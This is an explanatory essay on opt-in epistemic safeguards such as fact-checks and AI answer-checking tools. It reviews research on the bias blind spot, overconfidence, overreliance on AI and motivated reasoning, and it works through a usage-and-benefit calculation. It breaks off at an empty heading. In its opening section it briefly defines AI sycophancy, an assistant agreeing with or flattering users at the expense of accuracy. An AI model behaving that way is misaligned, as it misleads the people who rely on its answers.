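# Opt-in epistemic safeguards: who uses them, who benefits, and which should be on by default

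## What is an opt-in epistemic safeguard, and how could it miss the people who need it?

An epistemic safeguard is a tool, feature or piece of training meant to help a person form more accurate beliefs or catch errors. Examples include source links under an AI assistant's answer, fact-checks attached to viral posts, the slower reasoning mode that some chatbots offer, courses on common biases, and prompts that ask for the user's own answer before showing the machine's suggestion. Medicine used such safeguards long before chatbots, including diagnostic checklists and pauses in which a doctor has to rule out an alternative. Some errors come from a person's own reasoning and some from false information. AI systems add two more sources of error, overreliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong) and sycophancy (an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy).

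Many safeguards are opt-in, meaning that they stay off until the user turns them on or seeks them out. This leaves people free to ignore them, but the people who look up a fact-check may be those who would have doubted the claim anyway. If so, the safeguard reaches careful people and misses everyone else. This worry is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others.

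### Four settings

Besides opt-in, a safeguard can be on by default (active unless the user turns it off), compulsory (the user can't turn it off) or built-in (it changes the answer itself, without the user having to do anything). Most safeguards could be offered in more than one of these settings.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs in an experiment with 199 participants. They looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, most of them with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient three times in four. In one version, the AI's suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button, which made the explanation opt-in. Another version showed both from the start; a product that did the same and let users hide the explanation would have it on by default.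 A third made everyone wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, with no way to skip the wait. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, gives examples of built-in safeguards: replies that admit uncertainty, encourage the user to test a belief against reality, or recommend seeing a doctor.

A safeguard can be switched on without anyone paying attention to it. An explanation on every screen helps only the people who read it. Buçinca and her co-authors think most designers of explainable AI overlook this and assume that users will work through each explanation, although doing so takes effort and people avoid effort. In public health, *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* defines "agentic demand" as the actions that people and organisations must take for an intervention to have its intended effect. Opt-in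 safeguards demand the most, since the user has to find them, switch them on and then read them. A built-in safeguard, such as a stated doubt, demands the least, but it still doesn't help a reader who skims past it. Compulsory designs are harder to rank, because everyone has to sit through the 30-second wait but only some people will use it to think about the task.

### Three links in the worry

Here, a person's need for a safeguard means how much avoidable error they would make without it. An opt-in safeguard can fail people with high need because they don't notice the need, notice it but don't turn the safeguard on, or turn it on but gain little.

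The first step is noticing a possible error, because someone who doesn't suspect one has no reason to look for help. The bias blind spot, the tendency to judge oneself less prone to bias than other people, could prevent that suspicion.

But noticing does not guarantee that anyone turns a safeguard on. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, nearly all of whom worried about privacy. People who knew more, particularly about whether the platform trains its models on users' conversations, were more likely to take protective steps, but people who worried more were not. This is a correlation from a company researcher's survey, and it concerns data rather than beliefs, so it only illustrates that people can share a concern and still leave a setting unchanged. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric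 Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) is more directly relevant. It used 142 people's decisions about exercise prescriptions to work out which kind of AI support suits whom, and also found that people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking were unlikely to seek the AI's help when it was available only on request.

A user who opens a fact-check may still not benefit from it, because they may misread it, or read it correctly and dismiss it. Skill may not prevent them from dismissing it. The sophistication effect is the claim that motivated reasoning (reasoning bent toward a conclusion one wants to reach) is stronger in more knowledgeable or more able people. If that is right, then on some topics skilled people need safeguards more than their general competence suggests.

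The same uptake (the share of people offered a safeguard who use it) can have different causes, so in practice it matters to separate noticing a need for the safeguard from turning it on. Suppose 5% of a group use a tool. Perhaps one in ten notice a need and half of those act on it, or perhaps half notice a need and only one in ten of those can find the button. A better menu would help a lot in the second case but very little in the first.

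### What "sophisticated" means

Talk of safeguards missing "the people who need them" usually assumes that need falls as sophistication rises. Sophistication is an umbrella word, though, and researchers measure quite different things under it:

- Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests capture, such as working memory and speed of processing.
- Numeracy is ease with percentages, risks and probabilities.
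- AI literacy is knowing roughly how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. It is one kind of domain knowledge.
- Need for cognition is a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire.
- Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider other opinions, take contrary evidence seriously and put off a conclusion.

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, distinguish mainly between capacities and dispositions. Someone with the capacity to define a control group on an exam may lack the disposition to ask for one when a news story leaves it out. Stanovich and Toplak's 30-item scale of actively open-minded thinking, with items such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (agreement lowers the score), correlated with all 20 subtests in their battery of rational-thinking tasks.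 For 17 of the 20, it added information that cognitive ability did not provide. Dispositions also differ from one another, so a person can love puzzles but hate being contradicted. When the group revised their scale, they dropped items about enjoying brain-teasers because they considered these a measure of need for cognition.

*Susceptibility to poor arguments*, an online study of 1,325 Finns, found that these traits are only loosely related. Participants filled in questionnaires on need for cognition, intellectual humility, actively open-minded thinking and trust in intuition, and solved short problems in cognitive reflection (questions with a tempting wrong answer) and scientific reasoning. Correlations between the measures ranged from about .05 to .38 in absolute size, so even the most closely related pair shared only about 14% of their variance. The true relationships are probably stronger,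 because short scales with modest reliability lower correlations and the sample leaned heavily towards people with some university education, but the measures still can't substitute for one another. Need for cognition on its own was associated with better detection of bad arguments, but that association nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, familiarity with argumentation and the other measures. The study did not cover numeracy or AI literacy.

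So the "sophisticated users" in one experiment may be different people from those in the next. The trait that leads people to switch a tool on may also differ from the one that keeps them from error. If people opt in because they enjoy thinking but avoid mistakes because they are numerate, and the two traits are only weakly related, then an opt-in tool's users will vary more in how error-prone they are than the worry implies.

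### Intervention-generated inequality

Public health has had a name for a version of this problem since 1971, when Julian Tudor Hart proposed the inverse care law, which holds that medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most. Later writers added an inverse prevention law, which holds that the people with most to gain from prevention are the least likely to receive it. A related idea is intervention-generated inequality, a gap between groups that widens because an intervention helps the better-off group more. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, by Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, defines this strictly. The intervention must create a gap or widen an existing one, so a difference in benefit alone does not qualify, and researchers need to know who was worse off at the start. For an epistemic safeguard such as a fact-checking tool, that means measuring who makes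 more errors without it.

Such a gap can open at any stage of an intervention, as White, Adams and Heywood argued in a 2009 chapter, *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities*. They suggested that reliance on voluntary behaviour change was one likely cause. Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016), in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, compare two ways of getting folic acid to women, who need it around conception. One is a leaflet recommending supplements, and the other is a policy of adding folic acid to all commercial wheat flour. The leaflet resembles an opt-in safeguard because it works only if a woman reads it, understands it, buys the supplement and takes it. Fortified flour is more like a built-in safeguard, since she only has to keep eating bread. For illustration, Adams and colleagues assume that a fifth of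 women drop out at each of the leaflet's four steps, which leaves 41 in 100. If a better-off group lost only a tenth at each step, 66 in 100 would get through, so a ten-point difference at each step would become a 25-point gap by the end.

The evidence supports this picture only in part. Lorenc and colleagues drew on 12 systematic reviews and found that mass-media campaigns against smoking widened the gap between social groups, while free folic acid supplements narrowed it. Higher tobacco prices mostly narrowed it too, although one review found the opposite when it compared people by education. Workplace smoking bans widened the gap in smoking, even though people don't opt in to them. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 newer reviews. It found intervention-generated inequality only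 among interventions that demand a lot of individual effort, but most reviews of such interventions did not find it. Both findings are uncertain because only three of the 35 reviews were rated high quality. High demand on individuals therefore seems to be a good reason to check whether an intervention widens the gap, but not enough to assume that it does.

Food labels, which Hayre and colleagues also cover, are perhaps the closest public health equivalent to a warning on a post or a confidence score on an answer. Simple graded labels such as Nutri-Score improved people's choices, with the largest gains among poorer shoppers, while more complicated schemes sometimes led low-income men to make worse choices. All the shoppers had labels to look at, so the difference was how much work they had to do to interpret them.

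Researchers have since applied the idea to software. *Equity and Accessibility of Washington State's COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification Tool* used a model that looks for inequality in four places: access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. Access (whether people can get the tool at all) and adherence (whether they keep using it) are not among the three links above. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI interfaces. They treated people high in need for cognition as the privileged group, and found that cognitive forcing (making users think before they see or accept an AI's answer) helped that group most.

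### The arithmetic

A short formula keeps the claims apart. Let *u* be the chance that a given person uses the safeguard, and *b* the number of errors it prevents if that person does use it. The average benefit across everyone offered the safeguard is then

E[*ub*] = E[*u*] E[*b*] + Cov(*u*, *b*)

where E means the average over all those people. The first term is what the safeguard would achieve if its users were a random draw from the population. The second, the covariance, corrects for who the users really are. It is positive when the people likelier to use the tool are also the people it helps more, negative when they are the people it helps less, and zero when use and benefit are unrelated.

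In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI assistant users who each ask 100 questions, 200 are skilled and end up with 5 errors each, while the other 800 are less skilled and end up with 20 each. An opt-in checking tool attracts 40% of the skilled users (80 people) and 5% of the less skilled users (40 people). Two thirds of the tool's users are therefore skilled, which fits the worry that opt-in safeguards miss the people who need them.

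Suppose first that the tool halves the errors of anyone who uses it. The 80 skilled users avoid 2.5 errors each, or 200 in total, and the 40 less skilled users avoid 10 each, or 400 in total. Skilled people make up two thirds of the users but get one third of the benefit, because the less skilled users each made four times as many errors without the tool.

If the tool is harder to use well, it might still halve skilled users' errors but remove only a tenth of everyone else's. With the same uptake, the less skilled users would then avoid 80 errors in total, and the skilled users would get 71% of the benefit. The table also shows the results for each version of the tool when 90% of both groups use it.

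| Effect of the tool | Uptake (skilled / less skilled) | Errors prevented, skilled | Errors prevented, less skilled | Skilled share of benefit | Remaining errors per 100 answers (skilled / less skilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves everyone's errors | 40% / 5% | 200 | 400 | 33% | 4.0 / 19.5 |
| Halves skilled users' errors, removes a tenth of the others' | 40% / 5% | 200 | 80 | 71% | 4.0 / 19.9 |
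| Halves everyone's errors | 90% / 90% | 450 | 7,200 | 6% | 2.75 / 11.0 |
| Halves skilled users' errors, removes a tenth of the others' | 90% / 90% | 450 | 1,440 | 24% | 2.75 / 18.2 |

Evidence that mainly skilled people use a safeguard does not establish that they get most of the benefit. A usage log can show who turned a tool on, but working out who benefited also requires knowing how many errors each group was making and what fraction of them the tool removed.

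The formula also separates low uptake from misdirected uptake. In the first row, average uptake is 12% and the tool would prevent an average of 8.5 errors per person if everyone used it. Universal use would prevent 8,500 errors, and use by a random 12% of people would prevent 1,020. The actual figure is 600, and the covariance term accounts for the difference of 420. Of the 7,900 preventable errors that remain, 7,480 are due to low uptake and 420 to uptake being lower among the people who would benefit more. A designer who saw only that two thirds of the users were skilled might concentrate on targeting, even though low uptake is the larger problem.

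In the second row, the skilled get most of the benefit, yet the covariance is slightly positive (worth 28 errors) because the tool works a little better for skilled people (2.5 errors avoided against 2) and they are the ones using it. Uptake is therefore well matched to benefit but badly matched to need. Persuading more of the less skilled to use this tool would still help them, and a version that worked properly for them would help each of them five times as much.

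The last column shows whether the tool produces intervention-generated inequality in the strict sense. In the first row, the gap between the two groups widens from 15 errors to 15.5. The less skilled group receives twice as much of the total benefit, but it has four times as many people, so each gains half as much on average. In the fourth row, where nearly everyone uses the weaker tool, the gap is still 15.45. Only the third row narrows it substantially, to 8.25. Nobody in any row is worse off than before, and a reader who cares more about total error than about gaps may not mind the extra half-error in the first row.

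The example assumes that *b* stays the same as uptake rises to 90%. That is doubtful, because people who never asked for a check may read it less carefully than people who sought it out. But in the fourth row, the benefit per less skilled user would have to fall by about 94%, from 2 errors to roughly 0.11, before near-universal use helped that group no more than the opt-in version. The formula also counts only errors, not any delay or clutter the tool brings. Those would affect 120 people at 12% uptake and 900 at 90%, including some who made few errors to begin with.

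## Do people notice their own need for help?

The first step towards using an opt-in safeguard is suspecting that you might be wrong. Psychologists have studied in two ways whether people do this. Some ask people how prone they are to common biases, and find that nearly everyone has a bias blind spot, a tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. Others give people a test and compare their scores with how well they think they did. People are too optimistic on both measures, which is a good reason to expect low uptake of opt-in safeguards, but a much weaker reason to expect error-prone people to use them less than everyone else.

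### Measuring the blind spot

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire with 14 items. Each item describes one bias and avoids words like "error" where possible. The item on the halo effect, for instance, explains that some people think better of attractive people than they should. For each item, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they show the tendency and how much the average American does. The blind spot score is the rating for the average American minus the rating for oneself, averaged across the 14 items. Someone who rates the average American 5 and themselves 4 on every item scores +1.

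Among 661 American online workers, the average score was 1.48. About 85% scored significantly above zero at a lenient 10% threshold, and only one person scored significantly below it. The scores are also fairly stable. When 83 people from an earlier sample retook the questionnaire after eight days, their two scores correlated at .80. A split this lopsided is unlikely to mean that most people really are less biased than average, though that is possible in principle if a few people are extremely biased.

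The best-known explanation, given by Pronin (2006) in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, is that people check themselves for bias by looking inward. Bias mostly works outside awareness, so they find no sign of it and conclude that they were objective. They can't observe other people's thoughts, so they judge them by their behaviour, where the bias shows. A doctor who has accepted gifts from a drug company may remember no wish to favour its products, yet readily suspect a colleague who took the same gifts. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, found that participants gave introspection more weight than behaviour when they assessed their own bias, but not when they assessed someone else's. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, also blame naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is.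 People with that conviction tend to attribute disagreement to the other side's bias.

Pronin reports that the blind spot disappeared when people learned how little introspection reveals, and Scopelliti and colleagues mention related work in which feedback and training shrank it by up to 39%. But Pronin left open whether people who admit to bias then do anything about it. Someone could learn from such a lesson that they are biased and still never open a fact-check.

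### Do abler people see themselves more clearly?

Nothing in the introspection account gives clever people an advantage, because intelligence does not make unconscious processes visible. The correlations that Scopelliti and colleagues found between blind spot scores and various kinds of sophistication are small, and they point in different directions:

| Measure | People | Correlation with blind spot |
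|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 260 | +.16 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test (12 questions) | 101 | −.23 |
| Maths score on the SAT, a US college admissions test | 248 | −.13 |
| Verbal score on the SAT | 248 | +.10 (not significant) |
| Six tests of decision-making competence | 100 | average .08 (none significant) |

People who enjoy thinking had slightly larger blind spots, while people who resist tempting wrong answers had slightly smaller ones. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 5% of the variation in blind spots. Respondents reported their SAT scores from memory and may have overstated them.

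*Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found a more consistent pattern with classic cognitive biases, such as anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it). Participants who scored higher on the SAT, cognitive reflection, need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking tended to have larger blind spots. Recognising their biases did not protect participants either, since those with small blind spots committed the biases about as often as those with large ones.

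An article in the New Yorker, "Why smart people are stupid", turned this into the claim that intelligent people are more biased. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that West and his co-authors twice state the opposite about the wider literature, where abler people are less prone to most cognitive biases. The confusion comes from treating a blind spot as a measure of bias, when it is only a gap between two ratings. Suppose an able person's true level of bias is 3 on the seven-point scale, and they rate themselves 2 and other people 5. A less able person whose true level is 6 rates themselves 4 and other people 5. The able person has the larger blind spot and half the bias. (Motivated reasoning may be an exception to the rule that ability helps, and needs evidence of its own.)

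In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) used a reasoning test instead of remembered SAT scores in two experiments with 653 and 404 Americans and Canadians. People who reasoned better tended to have a larger blind spot (correlation +.20 in both experiments), as did people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (+.16 and +.19). The first experiment used Scopelliti's items, so the type of bias probably doesn't explain why West's and Scopelliti's results differed.

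The better reasoners' confidence may have been partly justified. In the second experiment, everyone also completed tasks that test for six biases, and people who scored higher on the reasoning test were less prone to three of them. But if self-ratings reflected real insight, people with a larger blind spot for a particular bias should have shown less of that bias, and this was true only for the halo effect. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that blind spots are simply accurate self-knowledge.

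Professional training doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. Zvereva and Kozlov (2021), in *Biases in ecological research*, asked 301 ecologists how strongly biases affect research. The ecologists called the impact on their own studies "negligible" seven times as often as the impact on other studies in their field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. Senior scientists were also more likely to describe themselves as "very well" aware of biases, although they recognised fewer types. The senior scientists' work may in fact have been less biased, which the survey couldn't test. Only 308 of the 779 people who opened the survey completed it, and those who did were probably more concerned about bias than their colleagues.

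### How much comes from the question?

Mandel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. In a typical blind spot item, participants first read that people show some tendency, and are then asked how much the average person shows it. A cooperative participant will more or less repeat what they have just read. But the description doesn't imply anything about that participant in particular, so their self-rating can vary. This could produce a gap between the two ratings even in people who know themselves perfectly well.

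Two predictions follow, and both held. Self-ratings varied more than ratings of others, and more people rated others above the midpoint of the scale than rated themselves above it (74% versus 50% in the first experiment, 78% versus 62% in the second). Mandel and colleagues also cite an early study in which people rated themselves as less biased than the average American but, on nearly every item, no less biased than one of their own parents. They found weaker support for the introspection account. Participants reported relying more on general behaviour than on introspection even when judging themselves, and an index of the introspective habit correlated with the blind spot at only .11.

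This evidence is suggestive, but not strong enough to dismiss the blind spot. Self-ratings would vary more under almost any theory, because participants differ from one another but all rate the same average person. The finding that more people rate others above the midpoint nearly restates the blind spot. People may also rate their parents as generously as they rate themselves. And asking people how much they introspected is an awkward way to test a theory about the limits of introspection. A better experiment would vary the wording, for instance by describing a bias without suggesting that it is common.

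The objection does make the size of the blind spot hard to interpret. On the same seven-point scale, the average gap was 1.48 points in Scopelliti's main sample but about half a point in each of Mandel's experiments. Scopelliti's respondents compared themselves with the average American, and Mandel's with the average survey respondent. The participants also came from different sources, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

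### Advice and training

Scopelliti and colleagues found two cases where blind spot scores predict how people behave in other tasks. That would be odd if the blind spot came entirely from the wording of the question.

In the first, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each guess they saw another participant's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers calculated the weight that people gave to this advice as

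(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. People with blind spot scores one standard deviation below the mean moved 22% of the way towards the advice, while those one standard deviation above it moved 16%. The difference fits the idea that people who feel objective discount other opinions. But even the humbler participants kept most of their first guess, when splitting the difference would usually work better if the other guess is about as good as one's own. Near-universal stubbornness mattered more here than the differences between people.

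The second case comes closer to a safeguard. Scopelliti and colleagues randomly assigned 297 people to read a short article about either the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated topic. The error is the habit of putting someone's behaviour down to their character when their situation explains it. The training article gave the example that a person who is nervous before a first bungee jump is not necessarily an anxious person. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to reveal the error. The training reduced errors overall, but by less among people with larger blind spots, and it had no statistically significant effect above a blind-spot score of 2.55. If scores were distributed as in the larger sample, roughly one person in eight would score above that cut-off.

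Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot is a barrier to training. Their regression coefficients also imply something else:

| Blind spot score | Errors out of 9, no training | Errors out of 9, with training | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

(These averages treat the blind spot scores as uncentred. The published table describes them as centred, but only the uncentred reading reproduces the reported average of 4.17 errors and the cut-off of 2.55.)

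Without training, people with large blind spots made fewer attribution errors than others. With training, everyone made about the same number. People who thought themselves objective may have dismissed the training article, or they may have had less to learn from it. The people who gained least also needed it least, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry. The interaction was only modestly significant (p = .03) and concerns a single bias, so it would be risky to rely much on either explanation. The experiment is also better evidence about who benefits from training than about who would seek it, since everyone in the training group received the article without having to ask.

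### Misjudging one's own skill

A blind spot score compares two opinions without testing who is right, whereas studies of skill can compare an opinion with a result. In the most famous of these, Kruger and Dunning (1999) found that students in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the least capable learners are the most confident in their approaches. This is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and it seems to directly support the worry about opt-in safeguards.

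But the figure doesn't fully support that lesson. Suppose everyone, whatever their skill, guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile. People in the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by 50 points, and people in the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 25. The weak students make the largest mistake, but they are no more confident than anyone else. If everyone feels the same need for help, weak students should be as likely as strong ones to use an opt-in safeguard, though still less likely than they ought to be.

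Research on false news has the same problem. Lyons and colleagues (2021) found that people who overrated their ability to spot false news were more susceptible to it. Overconfidence here is the difference between a person's self-rating and their performance, so poor performance raises it automatically. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, avoided this by measuring general confidence on a separate task. Participants guessed what six very blurry images showed and then estimated how many they had got right. The images were so hard to identify that these estimates were almost unrelated to actual scores, so they reflected confidence alone. Participants then judged 20 headlines, half of them false, and said how sure they were of each judgment.

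In the first sample of 503 people, those with more general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but a second sample of 498 showed no reliable relationship. In both samples, confidence in a particular judgment was associated with greater accuracy, mainly because people were surer when they correctly recognised true headlines. Someone who overestimates their own judgment may therefore still have useful doubts about a specific claim.

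People's confidence is a less reliable guide to their accuracy when claims are ambiguous. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, participants judged deliberately ambiguous headlines about ecology, democracy and social justice, and were about equally accurate however confident they felt. Vague and polarising headlines were especially likely to produce confident mistakes. Yet confidence drove participants' willingness to seek more information about a headline. This is the closest any of this research comes to observing people decide whether to use an opt-in safeguard. The result is discouraging because if confidence determines when people seek help but is unrelated to their accuracy, they won't seek help with many of their errors.

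### Judging one's own work with AI

An AI assistant makes self-assessment harder, because the user has to judge both their own reasoning and the machine's. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to prompt ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI, but they believed they had solved 16.5.

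Participants also overrated ChatGPT, thinking it would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, when it actually averaged 13.65. They may well have started from that estimate when judging their own scores. If so, how much people overestimate their own scores depends partly on the model. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, and if people used a system that answered nearly every question correctly, equally high estimates would be roughly accurate, at least on problems like these.

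Participants' confidence in an answer only weakly indicated whether it was correct. Confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer from the same participant, the correct answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second study of 452 people, which paid participants for judging themselves accurately and included its own group without AI, produced the same general pattern.

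Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately, but their detailed results support this for only one of the three parts of the literacy questionnaire. Higher self-rated technical understanding went with greater overestimation (a correlation of .21, or about 4% of the variation), while critical appraisal and practical application had no significant relationship with it. People who rated their technical understanding highly believed they had done better on the problems, but they had not.

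One simple explanation is that these people overrate themselves in general, including on AI literacy questionnaires. Research with students also suggests caution about such questionnaires. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills and self-monitoring did not predict how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task or how well they did. A workshop changed their behaviour more clearly than their self-ratings. An app that offered checking tools to new users who said they were not very good with AI would probably pick the wrong people.

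People can misjudge how much they rely on AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On the easy versions, such as adding 27 and 56, the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%. People who think they rarely use AI may not see why they would need protection from its mistakes.

### From overconfidence to uptake

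All this suggests that most people will underuse opt-in safeguards, but the blind spot will reduce uptake only to the extent that people decide whether they need help by comparing themselves with others. Someone can feel less biased than average and still admit to plenty of bias. When Scopelliti and colleagues first tested their scale, people rated themselves about 4 out of 7 on average, the midpoint, and rated the average American 5.4.

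Suppose it does suppress uptake, and by the same amount for everyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI users, if only 10% of each skill group notice a need and turn on the tool that halves errors, it prevents 850 errors, compared with 8,500 if everyone used it. That is a poor result, but 94% of the benefit goes to the less skilled group, which made most of the errors. A safeguard with this problem needs more users at every skill level.

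The usual worry is right only if less able people notice their need *less* than others do, and the correlations with ability don't settle whether they do. Even small correlations could matter if noticing is rare. Suppose that only the 10% of people with the smallest blind spots ever look for help, and that scores follow a bell curve. Mandel's correlation of +.20 between blind spot and reasoning ability would then mean that about 13% of people one standard deviation below average in ability look for help, against 7% of those one standard deviation above. Scopelliti's correlation of −.23 with cognitive reflection would mean nearly the opposite, 6% against 14%. An opt-in tool could therefore reach the people who need it about twice as well as it reaches everyone else, or about half as well, depending on whether reasoning ability or cognitive reflection is what matters.

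The test scores in the study by Fernandes and colleagues allow a more direct check by comparing the errors people made with the errors they thought they had made. The 110 participants in the lowest-scoring group got 9.2 of the 20 problems wrong on average, but believed they had got 4.7 wrong. The 22 in the highest-scoring group got 4 wrong and believed they had got 2.3 wrong. The lowest scorers overlooked the largest number of errors, but they still suspected about twice as many as the highest scorers did. If people sought help in proportion to the errors they suspected, the lowest scorers would seek it most. Fernandes and colleagues go further and argue that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanishes with AI. Using a statistical model that separates general optimism from random error in people's guesses, they found the effect in the earlier sample without AI but not among the AI users.

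Beginners may be worse off than these figures suggest. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent AI answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, especially among novices. An expert can still notice when a detail in a fluent but wrong answer contradicts what they know. A novice has less knowledge to check the answer against, and if it also arrives without any struggle, they may have no reason to suspect it. Opt-in tools could then miss the people who need them. But this depends more on knowledge of the subject than on general ability, so the same person could notice their need for help in one conversation and miss it in the next.

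## Are better reasoners less biased?

If the sophistication effect is real, the assumption that skilled people need safeguards least does not hold for contested political questions. Two well-known sets of experiments supported the effect, but larger and more recent ones mostly find that skilled people favour their own side about as much as everyone else does.

### Knowledge, intelligence and taking sides

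Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, proposed the sophistication effect as part of a wider theory of political reasoning. They argued that motivated reasoning is hard work, so it requires both a motive and an opportunity. Strong feelings about an issue provide the motive, and knowledge provides the opportunity, because a well-informed person has more facts to use against an unwelcome argument.

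Taber and Lodge tested this on 126 and then 136 students at Stony Brook University, measuring political knowledge with a 17-question quiz (for example, what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto). The students rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Even so, the students who knew most, and those who felt most strongly, consistently rated their own side's arguments as stronger. In a separate task, students could open 8 of 16 hidden arguments, each listed under the name of its source, and they tended to pick sources they agreed with.

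These samples were small and came from introductory politics courses, and comparing the top and bottom thirds for knowledge left only about 40 students in each group. A bigger problem is that there is no right answer to how strong an argument is. Someone who has followed the gun debate for years may know of real flaws in an argument that a newcomer finds persuasive. Their ratings will favour their own side more, but they aren't necessarily making more errors, and the need for a safeguard depends on errors.

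Keith Stanovich and Richard West, by contrast, found no sign that more intelligent students were either more or less prone to myside bias, the tendency to evaluate and produce evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. In one experiment, some students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students of above-average intelligence as among the rest. University students differ less in intelligence than the general public, however, which could hide a weak relationship.

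Intelligence did help with formal logic problems, in which people are told to assume that the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows. More intelligent people are better at setting a belief aside when someone tells them exactly what to set aside, but people rarely get such instructions in ordinary life. Taber and Lodge told their students to be fair, and the knowledgeable ones still favoured their own side. Perhaps "be objective" is too vague to follow, unlike a specific instruction such as "assume that everything people smoke is good for them".

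### The table task

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a problem that does have a right answer. They showed people the results of an imaginary study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns in public:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

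The raw counts suggest that the ban backfired. Among cities with a ban, crime rose in 223 and fell in only 75. Crime also rose in more cities with a ban (223) than without one (107). But the study included more than twice as many cities with a ban, so a fair comparison has to use proportions:

223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 75%

107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 84%

Crime was therefore less likely to rise in cities with a ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Only 41% of participants answered correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

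Each of the 1,111 American adults in the experiment saw one of four versions. Two were about guns. One had the column headings as above, and the other had them swapped, so that the ban looks harmful once the reader works out the proportions. The other two versions used the same numbers for a trial of a skin cream. Everyone also took a numeracy test.

More numerate people did much better on the skin cream table. On the gun table, they did better than less numerate people only when the right answer suited their politics (for liberals, that the ban reduced crime, and for conservatives, that it increased crime). Liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed most about the gun table when they were good with numbers.

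Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people's incentives. One citizen's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but a person with the wrong opinion can lose the trust of friends and coworkers. It therefore makes sense for each person to agree with their group, and numerate people are better equipped to find support for the group's view in complicated evidence. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition, and contrast it with the idea that people disagree about risks because they don't understand the science. If lack of understanding were the problem, the most numerate liberals and conservatives should have agreed more than others did.

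The design of the table suggests how the effect could arise. Suppose the proportions favour the ban, but the numbers initially seem to show the opposite. A conservative will welcome that first impression, so even a very numerate conservative may stop there. A liberal has a reason to look again, but only a numerate liberal will work out the proportions. Less numerate people on both sides get the answer wrong, so they appear less biased only because they lack the skill that would let their bias show.

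A hostile expert could also find real faults in this study. The comparison between cities was not a randomised trial, and the difference between 75% and 84% is only just statistically significant by a standard test (p ≈ .047). But participants only had to say which result the numbers supported, so these faults don't change the right answer.

### Repeating the experiment

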